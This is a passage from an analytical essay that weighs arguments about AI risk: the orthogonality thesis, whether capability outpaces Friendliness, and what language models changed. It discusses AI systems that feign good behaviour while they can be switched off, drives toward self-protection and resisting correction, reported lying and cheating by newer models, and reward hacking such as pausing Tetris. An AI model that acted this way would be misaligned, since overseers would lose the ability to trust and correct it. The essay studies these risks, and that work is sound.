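Yudkowsky had already reached a stronger conclusion by thinking about an optimizer's parts. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes an optimizer that takes in information from its senses and sends instructions to its limbs or motors. Between the two are a model, which links possible actions to possible outcomes, and a utility function over those outcomes. He thought one could get "an optimizer that would steer the future anywhere" by choosing the right utility function.

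In the usual notation, such a machine takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the machine takes that action, and $U(o)$ is the utility of the outcome. The goal enters only through $U$. Say a factory machine expects 900 paperclips and 100 staples from one setting, and 200 paperclips and 700 staples from another. If $U$ counts paperclips it chooses the first setting, and if $U$ counts staples it chooses the second. Its predictions are the same both times.

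The idea changed Yudkowsky's opinion of his own work. He had recommended Friendliness as a precaution, without being sure that a superintelligence could turn everything in its reach into paperclips. He now concluded that a goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity. To the extent that the design made sense, it would have converted everything into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

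This supports Bensinger's argument better than counting does. If the same predicting and planning machinery works with any utility function, engineers can build and improve it without knowing which function would be good for people. A Friendly function would then work as well as any other, if somebody could write one.

The inference depends on the system's design, however. Armstrong points out that if engineers write the utility function as a separate part of the program, goals are trivially independent of ability, because the engineers can substitute another function. But humans, neural networks, and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, need not have such a part. The process that gives these systems their ability may also shape their goals. Their ability might therefore not survive a change of goal, so Armstrong looks for other arguments to cover these cases.

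### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, named after the mathematical word for "at right angles", extends the idea beyond machines with a separate utility function. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. He claims that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

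There are exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong also excludes goals that would cripple any agent, such as one whose description fills five planets or one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense of skill at prediction and planning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at arranging his life so that all the pain falls on Tuesdays. Similarly, a philosopher may define full rationality to include good values,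 but a machine that isn't fully rational in this sense could still be very powerful.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that Yudkowsky and others edited, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In its example, aliens offer to pay a million dollars for every paperclip, and people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Under the weak form, some possible agent would do this work unpaid because it wants paperclips. Under the strong form, such an agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own nature, and its only difficulties are those of making paperclips. Neither form covers a goal that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

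One of the article's arguments is that if a million bits can describe a mind, the claim that some mind wants paperclips has $2^{1,000,000}$ chances to be true, one for each possible description. Arbital admits that one could argue the same way for any property. A critic in the article's discussion on Arbital compared this argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations "because there are so many integers". Mathematicians have proved that none does, even though there are infinitely many. The critic thought that a theorem might likewise show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

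Yudkowsky replied that the article goes on to stronger arguments. In one, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become kind, because a kinder machine would make fewer paperclips. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to keep its goal, but it doesn't show how a machine with that goal would become capable in the first place.

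Armstrong tries to fill this gap with an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. Somebody could connect one to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would ask which action leads to the most paperclips and take it, and together they would form a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle or connect it to such an AI.

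Armstrong distinguishes two ways to deny the thesis. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals, and "incompleteness" is the weaker claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes him for arguing only against convergence, which is a stronger claim than his opponents need to make. This is a little unfair, because Armstrong says his argument also works against incompleteness, though he admits it works less well there.

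### What can exist and what people build first

The thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. It would still be true if nearly every superintelligence ever built turned out to be kind, as long as an unkind one could exist. Arbital says that the thesis does not cover what researchers will want to build, and that it need not hold for every design. For example, a version of AIXI that runs on limited computing power can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds in the world.

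The strong form does not predict what people will build. An agent that wants paperclips may need no extra machinery and still not be as likely to appear as any other agent. A LessWrong reader made this distinction, saying he had seen no good argument that a noisy process for creating agents would be equally likely to produce every kind of goal. segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, accepts the basic thesis but objects to the predictions of doom that people derive from it. An autocorrect program doesn't check every possible correction at each keypress, because there are far too many. Engineers likewise don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds, so the proportion of unfriendly minds among those they build need not resemble the proportion among all possible minds.

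Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from a particular team with its own methods and aims, and he thinks that team will probably concentrate on a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals and that they will have to work to instill them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but hard to create, even for people who already know how to create the intelligence.

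Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, we can ask what they intended. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. If we know neither, we can still expect it to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as its own survival. The first two methods require facts about how people built the machine, which the thesis doesn't supply.

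He also claims that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. Bensinger needs a claim like this, which compares how hard two things are to build. It is plausible if programmers have to write the goal out in code, but probably false for a copy of a human brain, which would have human-like values from the start. Armstrong imagines operating on such a mind by taking a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", but he calls the idea speculative.

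## Whether building a superintelligence requires a theory of Friendliness

Bensinger suspected that Kruel believed nobody could build a superintelligence without first perfecting a theory of Friendliness. In their debate, Kruel made a slightly different argument. He said that the goals of a dangerous machine would be as hard to specify as any others, so a team that could build one could presumably build a good machine instead. Richard Loosemore and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought that a machine capable enough to be dangerous would also understand enough to avoid absurd disasters. If any of them is right, Bensinger can't treat ability and Friendliness as separate achievements.

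### The drives of a dangerous machine

Kruel took Bensinger to expect that an advanced AI would want to improve itself, be rational, keep its utility function unchanged, avoid fooling itself about its success, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Kruel thought programmers would have to get each of these drives right, and that all of them were very vague. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, whereas mathematics has exact rules but no definition of doing it well. Kruel thought a drive like self-protection was closer to "being better at mathematics than Terence Tao" than to winning at chess.

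He compared the expected disaster to a self-driving car that survives crashes perfectly but somehow runs over as many people as it can. Engineers who could make the car protect itself could presumably also make it avoid pedestrians.

Bensinger replied that the drives follow from almost any goal. He also pointed out that people win at chess even though evolution didn't design them for it and winning isn't their ultimate goal. Kruel answered that education, opponents and culture had taught people to play chess and to care about winning. He said he didn't dispute the danger of AIs modelled on the brain, which he treated as a different case from a seed AI.

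The systems that companies have since built acquire their abilities much as Kruel's chess players do. In pretraining, developers adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. They then reward answers that people approve of and, more recently, correct answers to problems that a program can check. Each stage uses a definite measure of success, so Kruel was right that improvement requires one. But developers don't have to define each skill separately. A network picks up some skill at chess, chemistry and persuasion during pretraining because those skills help it predict text.

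His doubts about the drives have held up better, at least for early chatbots. Matthew Barnett pointed out that these systems could explain what would happen if somebody shut them down, but didn't by default try to prevent it. A commenter replied that such models were "only a tiny bit agentic" and hadn't been trained to pursue long-term goals, so they weren't the kind of system people had been warning about. This reply is a reasonable defence of Bensinger, who was talking about machines that can steer events in many circumstances. Still, the chatbots showed that a system can know a great deal and be useful without trying to protect itself.

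### Knowing that a plan is wrong

Loosemore set out his argument more fully in a later paper and in a LessWrong discussion of it. He imagined a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries and whose planning system concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener knows this will leave smears of charcoal. It hears people in the kitchen protesting, and it knows enough about its own design to see that bad programming led to the plan. Loosemore asked why it wouldn't do something sensible, such as going into a safe mode. A machine that went ahead would be treating its planner as infallible, and he thought it ludicrous to expect this of a superintelligence.

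The example makes his case look easier than it is. The flamethrower fails at the gardener's own goal because it leaves charcoal instead of strawberries, so any good planner would reject it. Suppose instead that the gardener poisons every bird in the county to protect the strawberries, and delivers perfect ones. Nothing it knows about birds or angry neighbours suggests that the plan will produce fewer strawberries. To recognise the plan as a mistake, the gardener would have to judge it by what its makers wanted, and somebody would have to build it to do that.

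One commenter made a similar point about a machine whose plans are supposed to maximize a function called "programmersSatisfied". Loosemore expects the machine to notice that a high score won't satisfy the programmers. The commenter thought it more likely that the machine would ignore the name, or treat the function as a useful, exact definition of what satisfies them.

Another commenter thought that the two sides were picturing different machines. Loosemore pictured a uniform system in which knowledge about human happiness affects everything, including the planner. His critics pictured a separate goal component and wondered what could connect that knowledge to it. The risk does seem to depend on which design is used. If the same machinery interprets people's wishes and chooses plans, it is less likely to understand a wish perfectly and then ignore it when planning. Language models are closer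 to Loosemore's picture, since one network does both jobs.

Loosemore had in mind a design with thousands of weak constraints, which needn't all be satisfied. People recognise a scene in roughly this way, by settling on the interpretation that fits most of the clues. He argued that a monstrous plan could be chosen only if most of the constraints failed independently at the same time. With just eleven constraints, each independently wrong one time in ten, a majority would be wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. But if all eleven came from the same misleading examples, they could all be wrong together one time in ten. His opponent in the discussion added that a vision system has a right answer to learn from, whereas people disagree about ethics.

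Loosemore complained that his critics told stories in which engineers had done their best to make an AI safe, but wouldn't let him assume those engineers had used his fix. That is a fair complaint about the stories, but if somebody has to think of the fix and install it, safety doesn't come automatically with ability. Knowing which design reliably makes a very able machine act on human wishes would be a large part of a theory of Friendliness.

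### Common sense and true intelligence

In February 2021 Mitchell debated the AI researcher Stuart Russell on a podcast. The motion was that the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). According to a LessWrong post, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that if a general-purpose AI were given a simple task and burned up all the energy in the universe to carry it out, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied with the orthogonality thesis, and added that it seems very difficult to capture what we mean by "good" in a single objective written beforehand.

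The post suggests that Russell used "intelligent" to mean having flexible influence over the future, while Mitchell used it to mean something close to friendly or helpful. If so, Mitchell could be right about the word, but a machine that isn't intelligent in her sense could still burn up the energy.

Some of Mitchell's other work suggests a claim about what can be built, not only about words. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, complained that discussions of superhuman AI rest on flawed intuitions about intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which she described one such fallacy, the idea that we can characterise intelligence "purely", without considering the limitations, biases, strategies or goals of a particular kind of agent. The report warns against assuming that such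 features are quirks of human design, because any generally intelligent system may need them to some degree. If great ability requires human-like common sense about goals, then Bensinger is wrong about what people can build, whatever they call it.

But common sense may not include what would make a machine safe. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes it as both knowledge and the ability to use that knowledge to predict what will happen and guide action. A con man has both, since he knows what his victim hopes for, predicts what she will do, and acts on the prediction for his own benefit. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) likewise answers this kind of scepticism by pointing to intelligent people who largely lack ethics.

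A reader of the LessWrong post accepted that a generally capable AI would have a good chance of telling what we say from what we mean. He thought Mitchell was also assuming that it would look for similar mistakes in its own training and correct them. It might, but people who discover that they want something different from what their parents wanted them to want often stick with their own desire. (*The Superwisdom Thesis* claims that a self-improving AI must come to recognise objective value, partly because efficient shapes such as hexagons and spheres turn up everywhere, which is not much of an argument about morality.)

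Mitchell also thought that superintelligence was a long way off. The Computing Community Consortium quotes her as saying that seven decades of research had shown AI to be "so much harder than we thought", and also reports the worry that people can't design intelligence without fully understanding their own. Developers have nevertheless built very capable systems without an agreed theory of intelligence, which weakens the idea that people must understand a thing before they can build it. It should also make us a little cautious about Bensinger's position, since good conduct might come without a theory too.

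### Why Bensinger expected ability to come first

In his 2013 post, Bensinger gave three reasons for thinking that a very able AI may arrive before a theory of Friendliness. One was research inertia. Far more people were working on general AI than on Friendliness, and he thought they might never suddenly realise that they should switch.

This claim was about how researchers spent their time, so it could stop being true without any change in what intelligence is. The AI scientist Yann LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that making AI safe was an engineering problem, and that asking for a solution before anybody had the right design was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected developers to work on safety as a matter of course, because people don't want dangerous machines. He said developers wouldn't build a system they couldn't make safe.

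That assumes developers can tell in advance whether a system is unsafe. They may find out only by training and testing it, and by then they have already built it.

Bensinger also argued that intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, but Friendliness is useful for very few. He concluded that short-sighted people will be more interested in building capable machines than Friendly ones, and that a slightly botched Friendly AI is more likely to keep its intelligence than its Friendliness.

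Companies do have a commercial reason to train their systems to behave well, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes the wrong files. But this reason applies mainly to behaviour that customers and testers can see, and customers never see what a system would do with far more power than it has.

His conclusion about a botched AI seems stronger. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has good reason to keep its ability and no reason of its own to correct the goal. As long as people can switch it off, it may also have a reason to act as if it were Friendly, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence about its goal.

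The last reason was that people can approach intelligence by steps, while Friendliness is "an all-or-nothing target". If a machine becomes slightly better than a human at improving AI, it can make further improvements even if it started out clumsy. Bensinger thought it would be easy to put a reasoning machine in a feedback loop that rewards it for being smarter, but hard to find one that rewards increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

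He anticipated one aspect of later training. When a program can check the answer to a problem, developers can reward a model millions of times without asking anybody's opinion. They have also built a feedback loop for conduct by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and it has worked quite well on ordinary requests. But raters can only reward what looks right to them, so a false answer that convinces them gets as much reward as a true one.

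### What language models changed

Companies trained today's general-purpose systems without a theory of Friendliness. That supports Bensinger's claim about the order of events, but only for systems short of superintelligence. A theory might still become necessary later, just as people built houses without a theory of structures but need one to build skyscrapers.

These systems also interpret ordinary instructions well, which Bensinger had treated as an unsolved problem. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written in 2023, Barnett argues that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares should therefore consider alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, easier than they used to. His argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones so accurately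 that a machine could safely maximize it. He stresses that he isn't accusing the three of having thought AIs would never understand human values.

Barnett quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that extracting human preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett expects AI systems in the near future to handle such requests without dramatic failures. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-4 already gives reasonable answers to moral questions and generally does what he intends. Developers could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome is good, and use its answers as the function that MIRI said was missing.

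MIRI's reply, as Barnett summarises it, is that the hard part was always getting a machine to care about human values, and that GPT-4's understanding of them doesn't show that it cares. MIRI had drawn this distinction before such models existed. Its 2017 technical agenda observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for reproduction don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. A machine could likewise work out what its makers intended and have no motive to do it. Soares has also said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at any target at all, and that choosing the target is a much smaller part.

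Both sides can draw on Bensinger's 2013 post. It distinguishes knowing what people want from caring about it, but its argument also assumes that programmers have no machine to interpret their words while they build the seed AI. Language models have removed much of this obstacle, since they can interpret programmers' words well without being superintelligent.

Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would become this good at language so early, before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to someone who thought controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett is right that they should count AI's early skill with language as good news about one part of the problem, even if they always thought another part was harder.

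How far a language model can be trusted to pick out good plans depends partly on how hard a machine searches for them. Suppose the machine considers a million plans, of which ten are good and the rest bad. The language model gives full marks to all ten good plans, but also to one in every thousand bad ones. About 1,000 bad plans then get full marks, so a plan with full marks has only about a 1% chance of being good, even though the model judges 99.9% of plans correctly. A machine that considers only three plans would rarely run into such an error.

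Barnett thinks that demanding better-than-human judgement is unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI's writers used to say. In one of Yudkowsky's old examples, a man wishes for his mother to be farther from a burning building, and the wish-granting device throws her out of it. Anybody could see that this isn't what he wanted. So Barnett has a good case that the old examples called for no more than ordinary judgement, but ordinary judgement may not be enough for a machine that searches through millions of plans for the one with the highest score.

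### Conduct as systems become more capable

In a later exchange, Barnett said people kept missing his point that language models do what people intend, and don't merely understand it. A commenter answered that Bostrom had expected weak AIs to behave well. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it is helpful in ordinary ways, without pretending, because that is the best method it knows. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

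Barnett agreed that GPT-4's good behaviour might break down in a similar way at higher levels of intelligence. But he predicted that models would act much more independently within a few years and remain roughly as willing to accept correction.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes gives a reason to doubt this that depends on where a model's abilities come from. In pretraining, a network learns to produce the kind of text people write. People who write kindly usually aren't plotting anything, so a network that imitates them usually isn't either.

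Byrnes illustrates the importance of pretraining with partly made-up figures for a network's chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance is one in 10<sup>50</sup> before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on problems that a program can check. By Yudkowsky's measure, that is an improvement of about 164 bits, of which pretraining supplies 156. On these figures, about 95% of the improvement comes from imitating people, and the network picks up their habits in the process.

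The later stages may weaken those habits. Suppose that after pretraining 30% of a model's behaviour is nice and would stay nice, 3% is nice but would turn treacherous given the opportunity, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Developers who select for nice behaviour can remove the grumpy part, but they can't tell the stable part from the treacherous part, so the ratio between those two stays at ten to one. If the developers then reward success however the model achieves it, they may favour the treacherous part. Byrnes mentions reports from heavy users that newer models, which have had more of this training, lie and cheat more than older ones did. He grants that some of this comes from faulty training tasks that developers can fix.

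He is more worried about future AIs that learn from rewards alone, without imitating people. Programmers write those rewards in code, so he expects the literal-minded failures that people now joke about to return. For example, one game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Stories about machines misbehaving need checking. In 2023 Mitchell told The Hub that AI systems had no desires or agency of their own. She also looked into a report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and found that a person had suggested using a worker and had typed everything in.

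If newer models lie and cheat more, as the heavy users say, understanding what people intend isn't enough to make a model do it. Barnett's prediction could still be right, because it was mainly about whether models accept correction and shutdown, and a model could cheat on a task and still let people stop it. Cheating also wouldn't prove that a model has stable goals of its own.

### Whether Friendliness is all or nothing

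Bensinger supported "all or nothing" by arguing that a half-good being that edits its own morality is at least as likely to move towards 40% goodness as towards 60%.

If such a being starts at 50% and moves up or down ten points at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%, it ends up fully good half the time when both directions are equally likely. It ends up fully good 88% of the time when each step has a 60% chance of going up, and 12% of the time when that chance is 40%. Bensinger's wording allows anything from even odds to near-certain failure. People could push the odds above even by checking each change and reversing the bad ones. They would need to recognise a change for the worse, and the machine would have to let them reverse it. Developers can often do both with today's systems, but they might not be able to do either with a superintelligence.

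He also relied on the idea that human value is fragile, so that a small error in a goal can ruin the result. Yudkowsky's examples include a future in which an AI has left out boredom, and people spend eternity replaying a single perfect experience. Katja Grace has objected that the errors in these examples are of particular kinds. Other errors seem less disastrous. My neighbour's values differ from mine in many small ways, and I would rather not live under all of them, but I wouldn't call a world built around his values worthless.

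Yudkowsky has since described a lower standard. He says that when he calls alignment extremely difficult, he means that people can't expect current techniques to get the chance that a powerful AI kills everyone even below near-certainty. Meeting this standard doesn't require an AI that matches human values exactly, or certainty that it won't kill everyone. Many goals that fall well short of perfect Friendliness would be enough, so the target is larger than Bensinger's phrase suggests, even if Yudkowsky is right that people are not on course to hit it.

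The partial success of language models undermines the "all or nothing" description for systems that people can still correct. Developers have made models more helpful and less harmful by degrees, without a complete theory, and can learn from each failure. Bensinger, however, was thinking of a machine that rewrites itself and that nobody can stop. A remaining flaw in such a machine could matter far more, because people may not get the chance to fix it in a later version.

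AI systems might help people correct the flaws before that point. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) make a similar claim in the title of their paper "Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures". If it holds for much more capable systems, programmers could hand AIs part of the work that Bensinger thought programmers would have to do themselves. Byrnes doubts that using AIs to supervise other AIs will help much with the reward-driven systems he expects. The supervising AIs would also have to catch failures that no human has noticed, in systems that may have learned to behave well whenever somebody is checking.
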